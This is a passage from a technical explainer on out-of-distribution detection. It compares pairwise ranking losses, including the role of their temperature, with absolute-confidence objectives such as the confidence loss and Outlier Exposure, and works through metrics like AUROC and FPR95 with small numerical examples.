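# Pairwise ranking objectives for out-of-distribution detection, compared with absolute confidence objectives

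## Scores, thresholds and order in out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs from outside the data a machine-learning model learned to handle. A classifier learns from labelled examples of a fixed set of classes and can assign an input only to one of those classes, but people can give it any input. In an example from *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), users of a food classifier upload selfies. A model for skin lesions may receive pictures of a different skin condition, or of skin with no lesion at all. The model still returns one of its own labels, often with a high probability. A detector should catch such inputs first, so that the system can decline to answer or pass the case to a person.

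An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution, or belongs to the classes, that the model learned, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution or an unknown class. A detector gives each input x a single number, its score s(x), and a higher score means that x looks more in-distribution. The system accepts inputs that score at or above a chosen threshold and rejects the rest as OOD. It errs when it rejects an ID input or accepts an OOD one. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*).

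What counts as a different distribution depends on the application. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish covariate shift from semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the old labels still apply, as when cartoons replace photographs. Under semantic shift, the inputs belong to classes that were not in the training data, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives an image of an aeroplane. Most OOD research concerns semantic shift, because people usually want a model to handle cartoons rather than reject them. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the ID data, as a wolf resembles a dog, while far-OOD inputs look clearly different from it.

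### Neighbouring tasks

Several other fields study almost the same problem under other names, and their definitions do not quite agree.

Anomaly detection defines what is normal and looks for any departure from it. It treats the normal data as one block, even when they contain several classes. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add that its unfiltered training data may contain some anomalies. Novelty detection looks for new kinds of thing, usually to learn from them. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) gives a zebra among horses as an example of an anomaly and a new breed of horse as an example of a novelty. Salehi and colleagues instead define novelty detection as open-set recognition with a single known class.

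Open-set recognition and OOD detection for classifiers both require a classifier to label the known classes correctly and to detect inputs from unknown ones. They differ largely by convention. Open-set researchers usually split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, while OOD researchers take one whole dataset as ID and other datasets as OOD. Yang and colleagues also note that open-set recognition discourages additional training data, whereas OOD detection permits auxiliary outliers, which are examples used in training to represent future unknown inputs. Outlier detection has no separate training stage. All the observations are available at once, and the task is to find the ones that differ from the rest.

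A method that produces a score can often move from one of these fields to another, and many papers use the names interchangeably.

### The baseline of 2016

The usual starting point is a score that any classifier already supplies. Its last layer produces one number per class, the logit zₖ, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), as the score. When a network was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested with pictures of scenes as OOD data, a random CIFAR-10 test image outscored a random scene about 95% of the time. OOD inputs closer to the training data were harder to detect. For a part-of-speech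 tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, the figure was 80% for OOD words from tweets and 61% for those from blogs, whose style is nearer to newspaper prose.

A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, so its confidence could not be read as the probability that an image was a digit. The score still ranked images tolerably well because most real digits scored even higher. A randomly chosen digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time.

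A network can be very confident about noise partly because the softmax has no entry for "none of these", so the known classes share all the probability whatever the input. The exponential also magnifies small differences between the logits. With two classes, a lead of 3 gives a confidence of 95%, and a lead of 5 gives more than 99%. The learned features also contribute. Li and colleagues point out that a network that has learned only the features that separate cats from dogs can respond strongly to an aeroplane that happens to share one of them.

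Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that classifiers built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, can become arbitrarily confident far from the training data. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually stays in one region, where each logit changes along a straight line as α grows. Unless two classes have exactly the same linear part, in almost every direction one logit's lead over the others grows without limit and the confidence tends to 100%. Dividing the logits by a constant, the softmax temperature, does not prevent this, because the lead still grows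 without limit. The theorem requires that α can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, although they note that the same technique can in principle produce confident predictions there too.

Li and colleagues make the more basic objection that MSP measures doubt about which known label applies, while detection requires a measure of doubt about whether any known label applies. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with a thousand classes, show objects from more than one class, so a network is rightly unsure about their labels even though they are ID. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with OOD images, uncertainty-based scores ranked only about 60% of the pairs correctly. On a class of striped textures, the scores did no better than chance. Changing the threshold cannot fix these errors because it does not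 change the order.

### Three measures of a detector

Accuracy is a poor way to compare detectors. It depends on the threshold, and if one input in a hundred is OOD, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore adopted the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. With ID examples as the positive class, the curve plots the share of ID examples accepted against the share of OOD examples accepted, at every possible threshold. The area under it has a simple meaning. Let X be a random ID example and Y a random OOD example. Then

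AUROC = P(s(X) > s(Y)) + ½ P(s(X) = s(Y))

A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and an uninformative one has an AUROC of 0.5. The expected value doesn't depend on the ratio of ID to OOD examples in the test set, because each comparison is between one ID example and one OOD example. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, uses AUROC as its main measure of this kind.

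For example, suppose three ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs score 0.7 and 0.3. This gives six pairs of one ID and one OOD input. The ID inputs at 0.9 and 0.8 score above both OOD inputs, so four pairs are correctly ordered. The ID input at 0.6 scores above the OOD input at 0.3 but below the one at 0.7, which adds one more. Five of the six pairs are correctly ordered, so the AUROC is 0.83.

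FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, describes a single point on the ROC curve. It is the share of OOD examples that the detector accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of ID examples, so lower is better. In the small case, accepting at least 95% of the three ID inputs means accepting all of them, so the threshold has to drop to 0.6. The detector then also accepts the OOD input at 0.7, one of two, and the FPR95 is 50%. This definition follows *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), which treats ID as the positive class. Other papers treat OOD as positive. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) warn in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that FPR95 then means the share of ID examples rejected when the threshold catches 95% of OOD examples, which would be 33% for the same five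 scores. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

AUROC and FPR95 can rank the same detectors differently. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) provides an example, with nature photographs from iNaturalist as OOD data. MSP has an AUROC of 88.4%, compared with 87.2% for a score based on relative Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes. But at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID examples, MSP accepts 43% of the OOD photographs and the distance score accepts only 34%. The rankings can differ because FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring ID examples, while AUROC averages over all ID examples.

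How the 2016 baseline, MSP, compares with later methods on these measures depends on the method and the datasets. In the same results, its AUROC averages 81.6% over five OOD datasets, compared with 87.2% for ReAct, which cuts off unusually large activations inside the network. On two near-OOD sets in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), MSP averages 83.3%, slightly better than the 82.5% of the later energy score, which combines all the logits. MSP's FPR95 on those two sets is 55%, so a system that kept 95% of its legitimate inputs would also accept more than half of the OOD ones.

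Average precision brings in how common each group is. Precision is the share of true positives among the examples a detector selects at a given threshold, and recall is the share of all positives it selects. The documentation of scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a function in a standard Python library, gives the formula

AP = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

where Pₙ and Rₙ are precision and recall at the nth threshold. With ID as positive, the small case has precision 1 at the score 0.9, 1 at 0.8 and 3/4 at 0.6, and each step adds a third to the recall, so the average precision is 0.92. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) contains a neat way to see how the two measures are related. Set the threshold at the score of a random positive example. Average precision is the expected precision there, and AUROC is one minus the expected false positive rate. At the three ID scores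 above, the false positive rates are 0, 0 and 1/2, which gives 5/6 again.

The difference matters when OOD inputs are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of OOD inputs and wrongly rejects 5% of ID ones. About 95% of its rejections are correct if half of all inputs are OOD, but only about 15% are correct if one input in a hundred is OOD. AUROC is the same in both cases because the rates it is computed from do not change. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluation in image analysis, includes a case with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32 for the rare class.

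### What a change of scale does

Average precision depends on the mix of inputs, but like AUROC and FPR95, it depends on the scores only through their order. Replacing every score s(x) with g(s(x)), where g is any strictly increasing function, preserves both the order of the scores and their ties. AUROC therefore stays the same, because every pair of inputs compares as it did before. Average precision and FPR95 also stay the same, because their thresholds are taken from the scores. Applying g changes the thresholds along with the scores, so each threshold still selects the same inputs.

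A threshold that someone fixed in advance does not move. Here are the five scores again, with a threshold of 0.5:

| Score | ID inputs | OOD inputs | AUROC | Accepted at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.83 | three ID, one OOD |
| s² | 0.81, 0.64, 0.36 | 0.49, 0.09 | 0.83 | two ID, no OOD |
| s/2 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.35, 0.15 | 0.83 | nothing |
| (1 + s)/2 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.85, 0.65 | 0.83 | everything |

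These four detectors have the same AUROC, but if the threshold is left unchanged, one rejects every input and another accepts every input.

The optimal score also has no fixed scale. Let p(x) be the probability density of an input under the ID distribution and q(x) its density under the OOD distribution. Paplhám and colleagues use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to show that no score trades off the two errors better than the density ratio p(x)/q(x). Any strictly increasing function of the ratio, such as its logarithm, does equally well because it puts inputs in the same order.

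Humblot-Renaux and colleagues think that this freedom hides how sensitive a detector is to the choice of threshold, which practitioners need to know. They simulated scores for nine hypothetical detectors in three groups, with matching AUROC within each group. Of the three detectors with a perfect AUROC, one left a wide gap between its ID and OOD scores, so many thresholds would have worked. Another left such a narrow gap that a slightly misplaced threshold would have spoiled its results. A deployed system has to use one threshold, chosen before anyone knows which OOD inputs will arrive, so the detector with the wide gap is clearly safer.

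A pairwise ranking loss takes one ID and one OOD example, depends only on the difference between their scores, and trains the model to score the ID example higher. An absolute confidence objective takes each example separately and pushes its output towards a fixed level, such as high confidence in the right class for ID data and equal probability for every class for auxiliary outliers. Training on order would match how AUROC evaluates detectors, and the model would not have to reach particular score levels that AUROC does not reward. However, a detector in use applies a threshold to those levels, and training on order alone does not fix them.

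## The pairwise loss and its temperature

AUROC is the share of ID–OOD pairs that a detector puts in the right order, so the obvious way to train for it is to minimise the share in the wrong order. For an ID example x and an OOD example y, let

d = s(x) − s(y)

The pair is in the right order when d is positive. If the loss for a pair is 1 when d is negative, ½ when d is zero and 0 when d is positive, the average loss over all pairs is 1 − AUROC.

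A neural network cannot learn from this cost by gradient descent, which finds how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each of the network's parameters and then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In the earlier example, the ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and the OOD inputs score 0.7 and 0.3, so only the pair 0.6 and 0.7 is in the wrong order. Raising the 0.6 to 0.65 or lowering it to 0.5 still leaves one wrong pair out of six. The count changes only when two scores cross, and everywhere else its slope is zero, which gives gradient descent no direction to follow. Researchers therefore replace the cost with a function ℓ(d) that changes gradually with d, and average it over pairs.

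### Replacements for the count

*Benchmarking Deep AUROC Optimization* (Zhu, Wu and Yang, 2022) lists most of the usual pairwise losses, and *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds the exponential. The last four columns of the table below give −ℓ′(d), the weight of a pair in the gradient. The larger the weight, the harder training pushes the two scores apart. For losses with a margin, the margin is 1.

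| Loss | ℓ(d) | d = −3 | d = −0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − d) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared | (1 − d)² | 8 | 2.4 | 1 | −4 |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − d)² | 8 | 2.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential | exp(−d) | 20.1 | 1.22 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + exp(d)) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−d)) | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

The squared loss has a negative weight in the last column, so training pushes a well-separated pair back together. Tianbao Yang's *Deep AUC Maximization (DAM)* explains this fault by decomposing the loss. Averaged over all pairs, the squared loss equals the variance of the ID scores, plus the variance of the OOD scores, plus (1 − (a − b))², where a and b are the two mean scores. The last term penalises means that are too far apart as well as means that are too close. The decomposition also saves computation,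 because a dataset of n examples can contain on the order of n² pairs and the three terms can be computed without forming any. Yang's group keeps the two variances and replaces the last term with a squared hinge, which is zero once the means are far enough apart. Zhu and colleagues found this and similar "composite" losses generally more competitive than the pairwise ones on six image and six molecule datasets.

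At the other end of the table, the exponential loss gives too much weight to badly misranked pairs. A pair at d = −3 gets 16 times the weight of a pair at d = −0.2, so a few unlearnable or mislabelled examples can dominate a batch.

The sigmoid has the shape closest to the original count, and it nearly ignores such examples. It also has a useful symmetry, ℓ(d) + ℓ(−d) = 1. Suppose that a share ρ of the training pairs have their labels swapped, as happens when a collection of auxiliary outliers contains pictures of ID classes. The expected loss of a pair is then

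(1 − ρ)ℓ(d) + ρℓ(−d) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)ℓ(d)

which has its minimum in the same place as ℓ(d) as long as ρ is below one half. The price is that the sigmoid isn't convex, and badly misordered pairs get almost no correction. Zhu and colleagues also tested a barrier hinge, which has the same kind of symmetry over a limited range of d. It did better than the other losses on two chest X-ray tasks with especially noisy labels.

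Chen and colleagues exclude the sigmoid and look for a loss that gives worse errors more weight and gives no weight to pairs that already meet the margin. Of the other five losses, only the squared hinge does both. The logistic loss's weight levels off, so a pair at d = −10 gets barely more weight than a pair at d = −3. The plain hinge gives the same weight to every pair that falls short of the margin. If all the pairs in a batch fall short, the update depends only on the average gradient of the ID scores and the average gradient of the OOD scores. It then only pushes the average ID and OOD scores apart, which sometimes does little for the worst pairs.

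Pairwise training can also stall while many pairs are still badly wrong. Their contributions to the gradient may cancel on average, so that only random variation between batches moves the network. With B examples of each kind in a batch, the variance of that movement normally shrinks like 1/B, but for pairwise losses it can shrink like 1/B². In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, 76% of runs escaped from such a region when the variance shrank like 1/B, compared with 3% when it shrank like 1/B². To avoid the problem, they start with cross-entropy training or a pretrained model, so that few pairs are badly wrong when the pairwise phase begins. Yang likewise reports that training for AUROC from scratch works poorly, and his group first trains a standard classifier. All of this work is on two-class problems such as diagnosis, not on OOD detection, but training on ID examples and auxiliary outliers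 has the same mathematical form.

### The logistic loss as a model of contests

The logistic loss comes from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each competitor i has a strength rᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

Equal strengths give each side a 50% chance of winning, while a lead of 1 gives the stronger side 73% and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting the strengths to a record of results means maximising the probability of that record, or equivalently minimising the sum of −log σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) over all contests, where i is the winner and j the loser. Since −log σ(d) = log(1 + exp(−d)), this sum is the logistic loss. Training a detector with this loss therefore fits a Bradley–Terry model in which the scores are the strengths and the ID example wins every contest.

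It may seem odd to fit probabilities to contests that always end the same way. The uncertainty comes from the fact that similar inputs can turn up on both sides. Suppose someone draws one input from the ID density p and one from the OOD density q, and shows you the two inputs, u and v, without saying which is which. If both were equally likely to come first, the probability that u is the ID input is

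p(u)q(v) / (p(u)q(v) + p(v)q(u)) = σ( log p(u)/q(u) − log p(v)/q(v) )

This is exactly a Bradley–Terry model in which an input's strength is the logarithm of its density ratio. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves more generally that whenever the winners and losers come independently from two distributions, a Bradley–Terry model fits and the log density ratio is a suitable score. So with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the logistic loss leads to the best possible order. A later section discusses whether the other losses in the table do too. The strengths are fixed only up to a constant, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change their differences.

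### Dividing the difference by a temperature

Most uses of the logistic loss include a positive number T, the temperature:

L(d) = log(1 + exp(−d/T))

Some papers write it as a multiplier, β or s, equal to 1/T. The derivative gives the weight of a pair:

w(d) = −L′(d) = (1/T) · 1/(1 + exp(d/T))

The gradients on the ID and OOD scores are −w and +w, respectively. The weight w is close to 1/T for a badly misordered pair, exactly 1/(2T) at d = 0, and close to zero for a correctly ordered pair whose scores are far apart.

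Consider one pair in the right order with d = 0.5, and one in the wrong order with d = −0.2.

| T | Weight at d = 0.5 | Weight at d = −0.2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0488 | 0.0505 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.378 | 0.550 | 1.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 8.81 | 132 |

At T = 1, the wrongly ordered pair gets about 1.5 times the gradient of the correctly ordered one. At T = 0.1 it gets about 130 times as much, so the correctly ordered pair has almost no effect on training. But a low temperature doesn't single out the worst errors. At T = 0.1, a pair at d = −2 has a weight of 10.0, only slightly more than the 8.8 at d = −0.2, because both are near the maximum of 1/T. The flattening that Chen and colleagues object to begins at smaller errors as T falls.

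The factor 1/T also changes the overall size of the gradient, much as a change of learning rate would. Multiplying the loss by T removes this effect and makes the low-temperature limit easy to see:

max(0, −d) ≤ T · L(d) ≤ max(0, −d) + T log 2

The gap between the two bounds shrinks to zero as T falls, so T times the loss approaches max(0, −d), a hinge with no margin. In this limit, correctly ranked pairs add nothing and each wrongly ranked pair adds the size of its error, so the total is not a count of wrong pairs. A detector that gives every input the same score has d = 0 for every pair, so its limiting loss is zero, the same as a perfect detector's. At any positive temperature, its scaled loss is T log 2 per pair, and minimizing this remainder pushes tied scores apart.

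When T is large compared with the differences, the first terms of the Taylor series are

L(d) ≈ log 2 − d/(2T) + d²/(8T²)

At a high temperature, every pair has nearly the same weight, so the loss does little except separate the mean ID score from the mean OOD score, whose difference is the average of d over all pairs. The hinge loss behaves the same way when every pair falls short of its margin.

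Widening the gap between the mean ID and OOD scores does not necessarily improve the ranking. To see this, we can compare raising the top ID score from 0.9 to 2 with raising the lowest from 0.6 to 0.75, starting each time from the original five scores.

| Scores | AUROC | Loss at T = 10 | Loss at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.680 | 0.302 |
| 0.9 raised to 2 | 0.83 | 0.663 | 0.280 |
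| 0.6 raised to 0.75 | 1 | 0.677 | 0.156 |

The first change corrects no misordered pairs, while the second puts every pair in order. At T = 10, the first change still lowers the loss more because it moves the mean further. At T = 0.1, the second change nearly halves the loss, while the first hardly affects it.

### One ID example against many outliers

A common variant compares one ID example with n outliers at once. If d₁, …, dₙ are the differences between its score and theirs, the loss is

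log(1 + Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/T))

With one outlier, this is the loss above. It is also the softmax cross-entropy for picking the ID example out of the group, which representation learning researchers call InfoNCE.

The outliers now share one gradient, whose total is never more than 1/T. If outlier j has the score sⱼ, its share is

exp(sⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/T)

The outliers' shares of the gradient become equal as T grows, so training lowers their average score. As T approaches 0, the gradient concentrates on the highest-scoring outlier, and T times the loss approaches max(0, maxⱼ sⱼ − s(x)). For two outliers with scores of 0.7 and 0.3, the first receives 51% of the gradient at T = 10, 60% at T = 1 and 98% at T = 0.1.

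The number of outliers also affects how the gradient is divided among them. If one outlier scores 0.7 and 99 others score 0.3, the highest gets only 36% of the gradient at T = 0.1, because the other 99 together outweigh it. At T = 0.05, its share rises to 97%. A temperature that suits small batches may therefore be too high for large ones. A low temperature here also shifts the objective from the whole ROC curve towards the part where the detector accepts few outliers, which partial AUROC measures.

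Published detectors apply this form of loss to several kinds of quantity. *Out of distribution detection for skin and malaria images* (2021) describes a tuplet loss, which sets one example of the same class against several artificial outliers. The loss compares positions in the network's feature space instead of single scores, and a cross-entropy term keeps the classifier accurate. *Mining the Shadows* (Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues, 2026) builds on a ranking loss made of similar terms, but that loss compares classes for a single ID image and uses no outliers.

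### Temperature and the scale of the scores

The temperature enters the loss only through d/T. Multiplying every score by 10 and T by 10 leaves the loss unchanged. If a detector's last layer is linear, training can multiply all the scores by 10 by making that layer's parameters 10 times larger, so any loss reachable at one temperature is reachable at another. The best score at temperature T is T · log(p/q) plus a constant, so it ranks inputs in the same order at every T. The size of T relative to the spread of the scores is what matters during training.

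That spread changes during training. Once every training pair is in the right order, scaling up all the scores always lowers the loss, so the loss itself does not limit their growth. The nominal temperature therefore mostly describes the beginning of the run. If a run starts with T = 1 and differences around 0.5, the differences may later grow to around 5, and the loss will then weight the pairs as it would have at the start with T = 0.1.

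The temperature becomes a real choice when something restricts the scores:

- A sigmoid output keeps every score between 0 and 1, so d lies between −1 and 1. The largest possible weight is then exp(1/T) times the smallest. That is a factor of only 2.7 at T = 1, however wrong one pair and however right the other, and about 22,000 at T = 0.1.
- Some methods normalise the scores of each batch so that their squares add up to one. With 64 scores of equal size, each is 0.125 in absolute value and no difference exceeds 0.25. At T = 1 this is almost the high-temperature limit, with weights between 0.44 and 0.56.
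- A penalty on large scores, or on large parameters, makes it costly to compensate for a high temperature by scaling up.

Zhu and colleagues found that the sigmoid and this batch normalisation were both good choices for training on AUROC, so restricted scores are common in practice. Cosine similarities are restricted too. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a detector built on CLIP, a model that compares images with text. An image typically has a similarity of about 0.3 to a matching text and about 0.1 to one that doesn't match. That difference multiplies the odds of the matching text over the other by only 1.2 at a temperature of 1, but by almost 500 million at 0.01. Of the temperatures tested, 0.01 gave the best detection. This softmax temperature is applied after training, but the same arithmetic applies to bounded scores in a pairwise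 loss.

### A temperature experiment on ID–OOD pairs

*Can Molecular Foundation Models Know What They Don't Know?* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the logistic loss above to train on pairs of ID and OOD examples, and reports the effect of changing the temperature. Its method, Mole-PAIR, keeps fixed a pretrained model that turns a molecule into 512 numbers, and trains a small network on top to produce a score. The OOD molecules differ from the ID ones in size, scaffold (the core structure of the molecule) or assay (the laboratory test that produced the data).

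On the scaffold split of EC50, a drug-discovery dataset, Mole-PAIR had an AUROC of 0.970, against 0.677 for MSP. This doesn't show that ranking is better than absolute confidence, because Mole-PAIR trained on OOD molecules from the same source as those in the test, while MSP and the other baselines had no OOD examples. Even with that advantage, Mole-PAIR did slightly worse than a Mahalanobis distance on one of the twelve splits (0.614 against 0.638).

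On EC50, He and colleagues varied the temperature T from 100 down to 0.1. Detection on the size split was nearly perfect at every temperature. Detection was best at T = 2 on the assay split and at T = 0.2 on the scaffold split, where the AUROC was about 0.953. They conclude that harder shifts, such as scaffold, benefit from a stronger training signal.

The experiment may instead have measured how much regularisation each split tolerates. The ranking loss leaves the overall level of the scores free, so He and colleagues add a penalty of λ times the mean squared score of each group, with λ = 0.01 in this experiment. If each score is written as T times a rescaled score u, the ranking loss in terms of u has a temperature of 1, and the penalty becomes λT² times the mean square of u. Lowering T from 100 to 0.1 is therefore equivalent to lowering the penalty weight from 100 to 0.0001 at a fixed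 temperature. The best setting for the scaffold split corresponds to a penalty weight of 0.0004, and the best for the assay split to 0.04.

That reading doesn't explain all the results. When He and colleagues fixed T at 10 and varied λ instead, performance on the scaffold split was best at λ = 0.05, which corresponds to a rescaled penalty of 5. If training always reached the minimum of the loss, both experiments would lie on one curve, and that curve would need two peaks more than a factor of 10,000 apart. It seems more likely that step sizes, the cap on the gradient and chance differences between runs also affect the results. The main experiments used T = 10 and reached 0.970 on the same scaffold split, higher than the best value in the temperature experiment. I would not recommend T = 0.2 for other data based on these results.

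The theoretical appendix incorrectly gives the largest possible weight of a pair as 1/(2T), reached at d = 0. By the formula for w(d), which the appendix derives correctly, the weight keeps rising towards 1/T as the pair gets worse. The curvature of the loss does peak at d = 0.

### Softmax temperature is something else

Two well-known techniques in this field also use a temperature, but they divide the logits of a single input by it, replacing zₖ with zₖ/T in the softmax.

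In calibration, the aim is to make a classifier's confidence match its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. *Temperature scaling* does this by choosing one T for a trained classifier and dividing all its logits by it. (Knowledge distillation, in which one network learns from another's probabilities, uses a softmax temperature as well, to bring out the small probabilities.)

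*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduces ODIN, a detector that divides the logits by a temperature for a different purpose. ODIN slightly alters each image in the direction that raises its score, then computes MSP at a temperature of up to 1,000. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and crops from TinyImageNet as OOD data, FPR95 fell from 34.7% to 4.3% on one network. Salehi and colleagues point out that the resulting score may no longer be meaningful as a confidence. With ten classes and a top logit that exceeds the others by 10 on average, the score at T = 1,000 is about 0.101, barely above the 0.1 of a uniform guess.

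The reason why such a score can still work lies in the gaps between the largest logit and the others. If gᵢ is the gap to class i and there are K classes, then

MSP = 1 / (1 + Σᵢ exp(−gᵢ/T)) ≈ 1 / (K − Σᵢ gᵢ/T) for large T

where the sums run over the other classes. At a high temperature the score thus orders inputs by their average gap. At T = 1 the few smallest gaps decide almost everything. Liang and colleagues give the example of a dog picture, whose logit for "dog" may be close to the one for "cat" but far above the one for "truck". A high temperature gives the distance from "truck" its due. They found little further gain above T = 100, as one would expect once the approximation is good. The average gap is also a detection score in its own right, under the name LogitGap, and Denipitiyage and colleagues use it as their main one.

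A softmax temperature can therefore change the order of two inputs after training, which dividing a finished score s(x) by T never does. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give an example with three classes:

| Input | Logits | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 3 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 | 1 |
| B | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 | 1.55 |

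Input A scores higher than input B at T = 1 but lower at T = 3. B's top two logits are close, which lowers its confidence at T = 1, but its third logit is much smaller. With only two classes, confidence depends on a single gap between logits, so changing the temperature cannot reverse the order.

The same pattern occurs when a network labels every pixel of an image. According to *Dense open-set recognition with synthetic outliers generated by Real NVP* (2020), pixels on the border between two objects tend to have two large logits, like B, and a detector at T = 1 often rejects them by mistake. The outlier pixels it misses tend to have one logit above the rest, which are about equal, like A. Raising the temperature lowers the scores of these outliers more than those of the border pixels, and detection improves.

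Rabanser and Papernot expect few such reversals, because the scores of two inputs are equal only at isolated temperatures. In their calibration experiments, temperature scaling left the ranking of predictions largely unchanged. But if two scores cross at a temperature between 1 and 1,000, their order can be reversed at 1,000. Liang and colleagues improved AUROC by raising the temperature without altering the images, which is possible only if some pairs changed order.

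## Objectives that set absolute levels of confidence

The best-known methods that train on auxiliary outliers use absolute confidence objectives. Their losses are pointwise, meaning that each term depends on a single example. These losses began as small additions to ordinary classifier training.

### Equal probability for every class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, added one term to the usual cross-entropy and called the result the confidence loss:

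mean over ID examples of −log p_y + β · mean over outliers of KL(U ‖ p)

Here p_y is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, β is a positive weight, and U is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the prediction p is from U:

KL(U ‖ p) = −log K − (1/K) Σₖ log pₖ

The loss on an outlier is zero when the model predicts that all the classes are equally likely. With ten classes, a prediction of 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others gives a loss of 1.85. The full loss therefore sets a target for every example, which is 100% for the correct class of an in-distribution (ID) example and 10% for each class of an outlier.

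For an outlier, the derivative of the confidence loss with respect to logit k is pₖ − 1/K, which doesn't depend on any ID example. Suppose there are ten classes, and an outlier's top class has a probability of 30% while every ID example's is above 99%. The outlier already ranks below every ID example in confidence, but the loss keeps pushing the 30% down towards 10%.

The choice of outliers matters a great deal. In a two-dimensional example, Lee and colleagues scattered 100 outliers over a square 100 units wide, and the classifier stayed overconfident in areas near the ID data. When they drew the 100 outliers from a square 40 units wide, closer to the ID data, the classifier was confident only around its classes, and its confidence stayed low even far outside the smaller square.

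Results on images were less consistent. With house numbers from the SVHN dataset as ID data and CIFAR-10 as outliers, FPR95 on unseen pictures of scenes fell from 54% to 0%. When the two datasets were swapped, FPR95 on house numbers fell from 86% to 0.2%, but on the scenes it rose from 86% to almost 90%. The classifier had learned to reject house numbers but little other OOD data. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a second network to generate outliers that resemble the ID data but receive low confidence from the classifier. Using these outliers reduced FPR95 on the scenes to 61%.

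*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) replaced the generator with a large collection of real pictures. Its method, Outlier Exposure, usually fine-tunes a trained classifier. The outlier term is the cross-entropy between U and the prediction, which differs from Lee's KL term only by the constant log K and therefore has the same gradient. With pictures from the web as outliers, the average AUROC of MSP rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, generated outliers raised the average AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, while real ones raised it to 97.2%.

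The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. Fifty thousand web images worked almost as well as the full collection. When Hendrycks and colleagues instead drew the outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier from CIFAR-100, going from 10 outlier classes to 30 raised average precision (with OOD as the positive class) from 78.5% to 85.1%, and adding more classes barely helped.

Outlier Exposure isn't always pointwise. For PixelCNN++, a model that estimates the probability of a whole image, Hendrycks and colleagues used a pairwise hinge. If s(x) is the log-likelihood of an image divided by its number of pixels N, their loss is

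N · max(0, 1 − (s(x) − s(y)))

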